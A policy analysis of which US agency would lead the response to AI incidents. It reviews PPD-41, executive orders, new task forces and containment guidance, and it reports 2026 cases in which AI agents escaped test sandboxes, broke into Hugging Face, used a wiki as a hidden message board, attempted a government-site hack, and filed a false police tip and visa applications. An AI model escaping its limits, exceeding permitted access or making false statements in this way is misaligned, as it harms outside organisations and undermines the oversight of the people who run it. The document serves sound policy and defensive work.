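Threat response is designed for incidents in which there is somebody to catch. The directive assigns this role to the Justice Department because significant incidents "will often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". In a control incident, attribution and pursuit lose most of their purpose once investigators know that nobody directed the agent. Collecting evidence, linking related incidents and finding more victims, which are also part of threat response, would still be useful. The FBI would also have good reason to be involved until investigators know whether an attacker directed the agent.

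PPD-41 fits even less well when the main task is explaining why the model acted as it did. That work needs AI specialists, many of whom work for the developer. If the FBI is also considering whether the developer broke the law, the company's lawyers may advise those employees to say as little as possible. Investigators face this problem after industrial accidents too, but PPD-41 makes no provision for it.

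Asset response assumes that the victim and the source of the incident are different parties. After the test agent's escape, CISA would have two companies to help. The hospital supplier would need ordinary help closing security holes and checking its files. The developer would need to stop the agent and prevent another escape. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue that conventional security tools are essential for containment but may be insufficient, and that containment also requires advances in technical AI safety.

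The two companies might also need different kinds of recovery. PPD-41 directs responders to help victims return to normal operations as quickly as possible. That suits the supplier, but for the developer, normal operations could mean running the same agent again. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume. Johnson notes that they also want senior executives involved in decisions about pausing and restarting projects. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer could restart early, and PPD-41 gives CISA no power to stop it.

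Deference to the affected entity is the most awkward of the three. Letting the victim of an attack decide what to tell the public protects it from further harm and encourages victims to call for help. But PPD-41 does not define "affected entity", so a developer whose own agent caused the incident could claim the same treatment and gain considerable influence over what the public learns about its own failure.

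The government can still make a public statement when a significant federal interest requires one, and it need only coordinate with the company "to the extent possible". An outside victim can also disclose the incident, as Hugging Face did. Deferring to the company is therefore most troubling when the incident never leaves the developer's network, because no other company is in a position to disclose it.

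### Which other plans would apply

The virus case would fall mainly under FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023). Under the annex, HHS is the lead agency when the president has not made a Stafford Act declaration, and a national response has a unified coordination group. The annex also includes a separate plan for intentional incidents. An older version from 2008, the *Biological Incident Annex* to the National Response Framework, made HHS the primary agency for the health response to both terrorist attacks and natural outbreaks, so HHS could begin work before anyone knew where a disease had come from.

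Some control incidents would not clearly fall under any of the specialised plans. Suppose an AI agent at a large bank uses its legitimate access to make thousands of unauthorised payments. PPD-41 might not apply, because the payment system is working and nobody has broken into it. Officials could argue, however, that the payments damage the integrity of the bank's records. Financial regulators would act under their own powers. If several agencies became substantially involved and officials considered the event an emergency, HSPD-5 would make the Secretary of Homeland Security the coordinator by default.

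That default would change the structure of the response as well as its leader. PPD-41 divides the work among three lead agencies, whereas under HSPD-5 crisis management and dealing with the consequences are "a single, integrated function". Under PPD-44, however, preference goes to the agency with the most relevant legal authority, which for the payments might be the Treasury. Officials could reasonably choose either lead, although secretaries of homeland security have rarely used the role in this way.

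The Homeland Security default would be even less useful if an agent broke its limits inside a developer's network. Such an incident would hardly be an "emergency" in the ordinary sense, and the developer might be the only party involved. Adding another possible lead would not help, because no federal plan has a threshold low enough to cover such an incident.

### The case for extending existing plans

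The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan favours adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine" over building a separate system. The plan was partly a response to concerns about failures like the outage at hospitals and banks. CNAS supports much of this approach and calls the expansion of CISA's response playbooks "a smart move". It wants the updated playbooks to distinguish attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse that threaten infrastructure or national security. CNAS also suggests that an AI coordination body could borrow from PPD-41's structures while addressing problems specific to AI.

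Much of the case for extension comes from how little responders know on the first day. They can act immediately under a plan based on the damage, while a plan only for AI incidents might have to wait until somebody establishes that AI was involved. The agencies also have some relevant practice. In June 2024, CISA's partnership with industry ran an AI exercise with the FBI, NSA, ODNI and companies including Microsoft and OpenAI. It held another in September, and the two exercises informed its AI playbook. Katrina showed how much it can help when responders have already worked together, and a new plan with different leads could waste some of the experience these agencies have gained.

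Companies face a similar choice. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, recommends that they update their existing crisis plans, which exercises and real cyberattacks have already tested. He thinks few companies have updated theirs for AI yet.

Federal planners have extended a plan this way before. FEMA's *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025) added toxins to the biological annex without replacing it. The comparison is imperfect because toxins are closely related to the hazards the annex already covered, while an AI agent that misuses legitimate access is less like an ordinary cyberattack.

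Frequent incidents would be another reason to use existing procedures. Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as AI agents spread. If so, a special federal response to each would soon exhaust the agencies, and most incidents would have to go through ordinary channels.

### The case for a separate plan

Supporters of a separate plan reply that cyber plans rest on the wrong assumptions about what goes wrong. Nelson's (2026) slides for a NIST workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, give AI three possible roles in an incident: a target, a deceiver, or a tool that makes attackers or defenders more powerful. An agent acting on its own does not fit neatly into any of them. That is understandable in slides about cybersecurity guidance, but it shows how easily control incidents can be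 left out of a cyber framework.

Somani and colleagues found no common framework that governments and developers could use to analyse a loss of control, and no clear thresholds for when one should trigger an emergency response. The October 2026 guidance has since supplied a definition but no severity scores. PPD-41's scale cannot fully fill that gap because it measures likely harm to the country. An agent that repeatedly broke out of its limits without damaging anything could stay at the bottom of the scale, even if engineers thought the next version might be dangerous.

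*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) contains the most developed argument for separate planning. Gruetzemacher divides the incidents by cause. For accidental cases, such as automated systems interacting faster than people can supervise them, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic shutdowns prepared in advance, like those that halt trading during a stock market crash. For adversarial cases, where an AI system works against its operators, he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures that senior officials would have to authorise.

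At the lower end, Gruetzemacher's measures include isolating the system and monitoring it more closely. In the middle, they include shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. In the worst cases, governments would switch off power and other critical infrastructure and accept enormous damage. Officials could not sensibly wait until an emergency to work out who may order such steps. He also wants responders to remove the threat before they relax containment, which conflicts with PPD-41's preference for a quick return to normal.

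His argument covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which are much more extreme than most control incidents. A developer that can stop its agent has not reached that point. A catastrophe plan would therefore not change how most of the smaller incidents are handled. It would also require new law if agencies lack the authority to shut down private networks, because a president cannot create that authority by writing a plan.

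China offers a possible middle course by treating AI as a separate hazard within a general plan. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside cyberattacks, earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing does not show how well the response would work, but it avoids having to treat every AI emergency as a cyber incident.

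Extending PPD-41 looks like the better choice for AI-assisted attacks, stolen models and outages, because it already supplies most of what responders need. Control incidents need more than a new line in the definition, because officials would also have to settle who examines the model, who advises on restarting it, and how to treat a developer that is both a victim and the source of the harm. An annex to PPD-41 could contain those rules for incidents that endanger computers. Only a broader plan could cover the bank's unauthorised payments, but it would create a new boundary for agencies to argue over.

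Neither route is likely to be quick. CNAS points out that the National Cyber Incident Response Plan went eight years without a substantive revision. The 2024 draft update is apparently still unfinished. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the CIRCIA reporting rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the law.

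## Has the United States named an agency to lead?

As of early December 2026, no public federal document names an agency to lead the response to AI incidents in general. Since 2024, agencies have taken on many related jobs, such as testing models, finding software flaws and writing guidance. In October 2026, President Trump's new task force told companies to report incidents and began designing a way for them to do so. PPD-41 still names the lead agencies when an AI incident is also a significant cyber incident. In other cases, officials would have to rely on the general rules for domestic emergencies or choose a lead when the incident happens.

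### CISA's playbook and the AI Action Plan

Federal planners at first treated AI incidents as a kind of cyber incident, so the early work went to CISA. CISA ran two exercises with AI companies in 2024, then published a playbook in January 2025. The playbook explains what companies can voluntarily tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and how CISA will share it with others.

A company that follows CISA's playbook knows whom to call. But CISA wrote the playbook for itself and its partners, and no agency can put itself in charge of the others. The playbook also covers only cybersecurity, so a developer whose AI agent had misused access it already had might reasonably conclude that the playbook did not apply.

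The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a short passage on incident response, which divides the work between several departments:

- The Commerce Department, through NIST, works with industry to bring AI into the standards, methods and equipment that response teams use.
- CISA revises the playbooks that civilian agencies follow when somebody breaches their own networks, so that their security chiefs also consult AI officials.
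- The Defense Department, DHS and ODNI encourage the sharing of information about flaws in AI systems.

These steps all prepare for an incident, but none of them puts anyone in charge of the response. The plan is also a list of recommendations, so a president would still have needed an order or a directive to make any agency the lead.

### Executive Order 14409

Treasury became involved in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent brought together the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

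The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), hands out four main jobs:

- Treasury forms a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that they are real and helps decide which ones to fix first.
- The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities.
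- CISA issues binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' networks. It also helps states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools.
- The Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The word "incident" does not appear in the order. The clearinghouse is its closest equivalent to an operations centre. It could help in a case like the PHP flaws, where the urgent task was to distribute patches, but it has no role in stopping an agent that has escaped from a test. The NSA's classified test measures what a model could do and does not determine who acts once a model has done it. The instruction on prosecutions covers "anyone who utilizes AI" to enter a computer illegally, wording that fits poorly when nobody told the agent to do so.

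The order leaves some doubt about who leads even the tasks it assigns. It makes Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for the classified test and for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a lead for each task, putting the NSA first for one part of this work and Treasury first for another. It also found that the order did not make clear which organisations should do some of the technical work, and that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

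The White House seems to have given weight to which officials were most active at the time, and those officials can change quickly. Agencies' past experience does not explain the choices very well. Horizon notes that Treasury had very limited involvement in AI policy six months before the order. NIST's AI centre, which already had testing agreements with developers, received only a consulting role through its parent agency. CISA took on new duties after losing about a third of its staff in a year.

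### The national security memorandum

Three days after the order, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this help could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. Horizon adds that the Director of National Intelligence leads the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI.

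These relationships could help a company in an emergency, because its engineers would already know people at the NSA. But the White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, does not mention a lead for incidents. The directive makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the AI in their own organisations, which resembles PPD-41's exceptions for military and intelligence networks and does not help with an incident at a private developer.

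The memorandum could complicate a response because it directs agencies to ensure that nobody, including a commercial supplier, can disable, degrade or modify without prior approval an AI system that American troops depend on. This provision was probably meant to stop suppliers from cutting off the military, but the White House summary lists no exception for emergencies. If a developer found that a model was evading its controls and wanted to shut down every copy at once, it might have to leave the military's copy running until somebody approved the shutdown. The summary does not identify who would give that approval.

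### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The voluntary framework for reviewing models was due by 1 August 2026. The administration does not appear to have published it, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers incidents. Under the order, participating developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

That access might matter a good deal in practice, because government testers who had already worked with an unreleased model would have a head start in explaining its behaviour if it were involved in an incident. One of the models behind the Hugging Face breach in July was unreleased, as Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). However, developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using the framework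 to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

In September the chief executives of six AI companies signed an accord with the White House. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump has called it "morally binding", which suggests that a company could ignore it without breaking the law. An executive order from about the same time told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The change can mislead anyone comparing documents. For instance, the NSA's AI Security Center appears in the October guidance as its Super Intelligence Security Center.

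### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It is the body that comes closest to a federal lead on AI, and he chose four officials to run it:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it.
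- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, is a vice chair.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.
- Andrew Ferguson became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

According to Open Magazine, the task force's job is to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with industry and public groups. Directing a response is a different job. The lead has to decide within hours which agency calls the developer and who briefs the hospitals, while a policy task such as reconciling departments' views on testing might take months.

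The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The White House does not appear to have published the charter, and Stan gives perhaps the fullest public account of what followed. Adoption started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

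Hoefer writes that the task force demanded immediate disclosure and told developers to move quickly to repair any harm. Its four leaders later warned companies, in a statement quoted by Stan, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action."

It is less clear what would happen to a company that reported late. Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg. The demand therefore seems to rest on the government's general leverage over the companies, some of which are its suppliers. That leverage may be enough for a large developer with federal contracts, but it would be weaker against a small one.

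The task force gave Michael the job of building a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules), which is meant to give the government early warning. His appointment does not settle who would act on the warnings. A Pentagon research office would be an unusual choice to help a hospital supplier restore its files.

CISA is not one of the four leaders, although it leads asset response under PPD-41 and helped write the federal guidance on control incidents. Clayton's office, ODNI, leads only intelligence support. The task force could still call on CISA, and agencies often cooperate without sharing leadership. But the official building the reporting system and the agency most likely to help victims now answer to different departments, so someone will have to coordinate their work.

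Clayton's position has become stronger since October. He and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, were to run a working group on the September accord. Clayton is now also acting National Cyber Director, so he may fill both roles in the group. He is probably the official best placed to bring agencies together after an AI incident, but his influence comes from the several jobs he happens to hold. It would disappear, or at least shrink, if the Senate confirmed a new National Cyber Director.

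The Justice Department has since set up a body with a confusingly similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. It is meant to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. That purpose suits AI-assisted crime and model theft but is less obviously relevant to an AI agent that nobody manipulated.

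### The ten voluntary practices

On 16 October, the day after the task force met, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the guidance that defines a control incident. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists its ten practices by stage:

- **Prepare:** design technical controls, and get staff and the organisation ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitoring systems.
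- **Respond:** collect, keep and analyse evidence, then limit and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

Much of the guidance is engineering advice for companies that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, and routing that traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise developers to look for channels through which an agent could copy its own weights, build ways to stop the agent quickly, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

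Some of the document's organisational advice would help whichever agency led a response. It advises developers to practise for control incidents, work with independent auditors and open a channel for outsiders to report problems. The channel is particularly useful because the victim may notice an escaped agent before its developer does. Johnson calls the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments in which companies test models.

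The ninth practice, "Notify Government," bears most directly on who would take charge. The document is voluntary, so it cannot require a developer to notify a particular agency by a set time. It also cannot put one of the three agencies that wrote it in charge of the others, because they belong to separate departments (Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security). A president or Congress would have to name the lead.

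The timing of a call also depends on how serious the developer thinks the incident is. Under the guidance, each developer sets its own criteria and severity scores, so two companies could both follow it and still treat the same escape differently. One might call the federal government within the hour, while the other might log the escape as minor and mention it weeks later.

Six weeks after publication, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta's article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Neither the ninth practice nor the task force's warnings had changed that. Slides from a May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notification to a "designated government body or authority". By that definition,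 the federal government was asking for reports before it had publicly designated a body to receive them.

### Where the law already sends reports

Some laws require incident reports, but the reports go to different places. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state may pass reports on to the federal government but does not have to.

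California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it has a separate category for some models that deceive their developers. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, so a US developer had a clearer route for reporting the breach to the EU than to the US federal government.

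New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Reports would go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the incidents of 2026.

States cannot decide who leads the federal response, though their choices may influence it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. The state's emergency office could receive the first official report because the law requires a report there.

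The federal rule on cyber incidents under CIRCIA would require companies to send incident reports to CISA as well. The rule had already been delayed, partly because of a shutdown at DHS, when CISA said in July that it expected to finish by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino reported that the rule was still unfinished in November.

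If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and shut down part of a large hospital's network, the hospital might have to tell CISA within 72 hours under CIRCIA. The developer would be expected to tell the task force immediately, through a system Michael is still designing. If a patient died, the developer would probably also have to report the incident to California. The hospital might also call the FBI, since it could not tell whether the intruder was a criminal.

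All four reports could be accurate and still appear to describe separate events. PPD-41 reduces this risk by requiring agencies to notify one another, but that requirement does not apply to California, and no equivalent public rule covers a control incident outside the cyber domain.

### Who holds each job

Looking at each function of the response separately is more useful than looking for a single lead agency. Some functions have one experienced agency in charge, while others have several or none.

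| Function | Who holds it in early December 2026 | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Michael is designing the federal system for AI companies; CISA and the FBI take cyber reports; California takes reports under its own law | Which federal body receives a report of a control incident, and who must act on it |
| Investigating | The FBI, for crimes and cyber intrusions | Who investigates when an agent acted alone and probably no one committed a crime |
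| Helping victims | CISA, for cyber incidents | Who helps when the harm is outside the cyber domain |
| Technical analysis | CAISSI and the NSA both have relevant expertise | Which of them examines the model after an incident, and on what authority |
| Ordering a halt | The developer, in most cases; Commerce has limited a model's foreign availability through export controls | Who can order a developer to stop an agent inside the United States |
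| Informing the public | The FBI, CISA and the NSA issue warnings; the developer may make its own disclosure | Who speaks for the government as a whole |

Investigation and help for victims are the most settled functions because they carry over from ordinary cyber incidents. On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of AI-driven attacks on several infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It based the warning partly on reports from victims and its own investigations. Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December, in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, that CISA had just issued advice on containing such intrusions faster.

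These warnings are good evidence that the usual agencies can handle attackers who use AI, but little evidence about control incidents, because each case involved people who had chosen to attack somebody.

The overlap in technical analysis is more awkward. CAISSI has worked with the developers for longer, but Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director the decision on covered models. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others argued in June that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. Horizon called CAISSI's future role an open question. The two agencies' joint guidance in October shows that they can cooperate, but it does not establish which of them would send staff to a developer's office after an AI agent escaped.

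The largest gap is the lack of a clear power to order a halt. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. The Congressional Research Service also cites the administration's decision to require Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The government can therefore put real pressure on a developer. But export controls are meant to govern what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, and they would be poorly suited to stopping an agent in a data centre in Virginia.

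Federal guidance encourages developers to write policies on when to shut down a model or a test. If a company refused to follow its own policy, officials would have to find an existing power that applied, perhaps through a court. Working that out for the first time during an incident would take time they might not have.

### Whether the question is settled

The answer depends on what "lead" means. The Super Intelligence Force is responsible for coordinating AI policy, at least for now. An official is responsible for designing a system to receive reports from AI companies, but there is little public sign that it is working yet. An agency is assigned to lead the response only when another plan names one, as PPD-41 does for significant cyber incidents and the biological annex does for outbreaks.

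Outside assessments mostly support this reading, though several address reporting rather than command. Arnold and Llerena argued in July that the Hugging Face breach showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. GovAI found that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that independent parties investigate them. It notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, which suggests that the reporting rules had not made those incidents public.

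There is less evidence on leadership itself. Somani and colleagues called for comprehensive emergency protocols for loss of control in July 2025, before any of the 2026 orders. CNAS proposed an AI coordination body, which makes most sense if no such body already exists. Horizon, whose guide covers the agencies one by one, wrote in June 2026 that it was hard to predict which would play leading roles. None of these groups could see classified plans, and the task force has been set up since they wrote.

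The United States may have named a lead agency for AI incidents without disclosing it, perhaps in a secret annex. The review framework is unpublished, the task force's charter does not seem to be public, and the NSA's test for covered models is classified. Presidents have also kept response plans from most of the people who needed them, as the White House did at first with PPD-44.

There is some reason to doubt that the White House has decided who would lead. In October, after a summer of escapes, the task force was still assigning Michael to design a reporting process, and it has 120 days to settle basic questions about how the government handles the technology. An administration with a finished response plan would have had less need for either. This is only indirect evidence, because the White House could have decided who leads without deciding how companies should report.

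A secret designation would also solve only part of the problem. If enough officials had read it, it could stop agencies from arguing over who calls the first meeting, but a developer's security chief still would not know whom to contact during an incident. The White House published PPD-41 partly because companies wanted to know this.

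## Who took charge in the AI incidents of 2026?

No single agency took charge. Developers stopped their own models and decided when to tell the people affected, and government bodies mostly answered for their own systems. That changed a little on 9 October, when the leaders of the new Super Intelligence Force (SIF) issued a statement on behalf of the whole administration. None of the year's incidents came close to a national emergency, so they are better evidence of how the federal government learns about incidents than of how it would command a response.

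### Hugging Face and the summer's disclosures

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI took about a week to notice, according to the Center for a New American Security. It disclosed the escape on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called it the most severe event the company had seen, in a post quoted in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

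Hugging Face made the break-in public too, and OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities. It is less clear when OpenAI first told a US agency, which agency it told, or whether federal officials ever met as a group to discuss the incident. PPD-41's requirement that agencies alert one another helps only after one of them learns of an incident.

Some of the public questioning came from individual members of Congress. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Altman on 10 August and received an answer on 31 August. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Representative Casar's office (2026) called the answer insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. Casar also thought the answer revealed serious security errors by OpenAI and in the outside software it used. A single member of Congress cannot compel a company to release its logs, so six weeks after the disclosure Casar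 still had only OpenAI's own account.

Other developers began to check their records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. The search missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which it disclosed on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It said it had notified everyone affected.

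Outsiders found some of the other activity before OpenAI publicly mentioned it. On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about agents that used a German wiki as a message board. Two days later, Nolan (2026) described further sites that independent researchers had identified, in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) the same day describes the German site as abandoned. OpenAI might therefore have struggled to find an owner to notify, which may partly explain its silence but not why it told nobody else.

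### OpenAI's agents on federal websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had taken publicly available information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and accessed Census Bureau data. OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to SEC systems.

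Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, separately reported the same day that agents "appearing to originate from OpenAI" had tried a simple hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office and failed. DiMolfetta (2026) attributes the attempt to OpenAI without that caveat in the headline, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*. OpenAI said only that it was reviewing Transluce's report.

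OpenAI got some of its information about these agents from an outside lab, Transluce. A Transluce spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lab had found data on the open web about the agents' activities on government sites and had brought it to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was notifying organisations whenever it identified a possible effect on their systems. It is unclear when the agents visited the sites, or when OpenAI told the SEC and the Census Bureau. The Education Department must have known by 25 September, because a spokesperson said that day that its reviews had found no sign of any impact on its website or databases.

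The Education Department spoke only for itself. In the Associated Press report, the public reassurance about the SEC came from OpenAI, whose agents had made the visits. OpenAI may well be right, but it can see only what its agents did, while the SEC can see what happened on its own servers.

Nobody appears to have spoken for the government as a whole. President Trump had not yet announced the SIF, and it is unclear whether any other group of officials shared information. They had reason to, because Transluce also found unexpected activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. Transluce could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. If some of the agents belonged to another developer, OpenAI would probably not find them in its review.

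Much of this was hardly an incident. Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by then involved agents reading public web pages to answer research questions, often on government sites because these are reliable. OpenAI also pointed out that notifying an organisation does not mean a security incident occurred. The attempt on the Education Department's site is harder to dismiss, and officials could not have known which kind of activity they were dealing with until someone had reviewed it all. According to DiMolfetta, former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems without anyone intending it.

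### Visa applications and a false murder tip

The two best-documented cases are Anthropic's. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on 9 October 2026, describes models submitting forms they should not have, running commands on someone else's server, and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

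The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic had asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the night of 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

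Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police timeline in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report dates the notification to 8 October. Anthropic and the police reportedly met that day, which may explain the difference. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their records, where it had been marked as spam and no detective had seen it.

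The first visa application that a model submitted on the State Department's website, in May, went unnoticed for longer. Another 19 followed in August. Anthropic told the State Department about the applications on 8 October (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). An official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

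This time the SIF's leaders spoke for the administration. They told Anthropic to be open immediately with the public and the organisations involved, and to provide "remediation services" to those organisations and to any Americans it had harmed. They then told all AI companies that reporting and fixing such incidents was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as the task force's first "action", prompted by the visa applications.

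The SIF acted quickly but was apparently among the last to hear. In the statement, which Curi and colleagues published on 9 October, the SIF's leaders said that Anthropic had contacted them "earlier today". That would be a day after the State Department heard and two days after the Philadelphia police did, although Anthropic may have briefed other White House officials sooner. The SIF did not hold its first official meeting until 15 October. It does not appear to have announced any earlier gathering of the affected agencies.

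In their statement, the SIF's leaders told companies to cooperate with "federal and state law enforcement authorities", but did not name the FBI, CISA or any other agency to call, or say who would check that Anthropic had provided the remediation. They also called the activity "fraudulent", which usually implies an intention to deceive. Anthropic thought that the model behind the police tip had only been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. It is unclear whether any federal investigator has examined the model's records to see which description is more accurate.

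### How long it took for news to arrive

The table gives the intervals as far as the public record allows.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected body heard | From event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude model enters an outside organisation's system | January | August | By 9 September | At least six months |
| One visa application on the State Department's site | May | Late September | 8 October | More than four months |
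| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | July | About a week later | Unclear; OpenAI's public disclosure came on 21 July | Unclear |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October (8 October in Anthropic's report) | 81 or 82 days |
| 19 visa applications on the State Department's site | August | Late September | 8 October | Between 38 and 68 days |
| OpenAI's agents use SEC and Census Bureau data | Unclear | By 25 September | Unclear | Unclear |
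| Attempt on an Education Department site | Unclear | Unclear; Transluce reported it on 25 September | By 25 September | Unclear |

Most of the delay came before the developer knew anything had happened. In the Philadelphia case, 72 days passed before Anthropic found the tip and another nine before it told the police. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", which treats two different problems as one. A named lead agency with a phone number could have shortened the nine days, but it could have shortened the 72 only if it also had some way to make developers search their records sooner.

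If Anthropic had noticed the visa application in May, it could probably have prevented the 19 in August. A federal lead could not have warned the State Department in between, because nobody knew there was a problem.

After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its review to roughly 481 million transcripts, used an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude read those. On 9 September it reported no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. Less than three weeks later it found the police tip. The two findings are consistent, because Anthropic considers the later cases much less severe, but an official who read only the September report could easily have concluded that the search was over.

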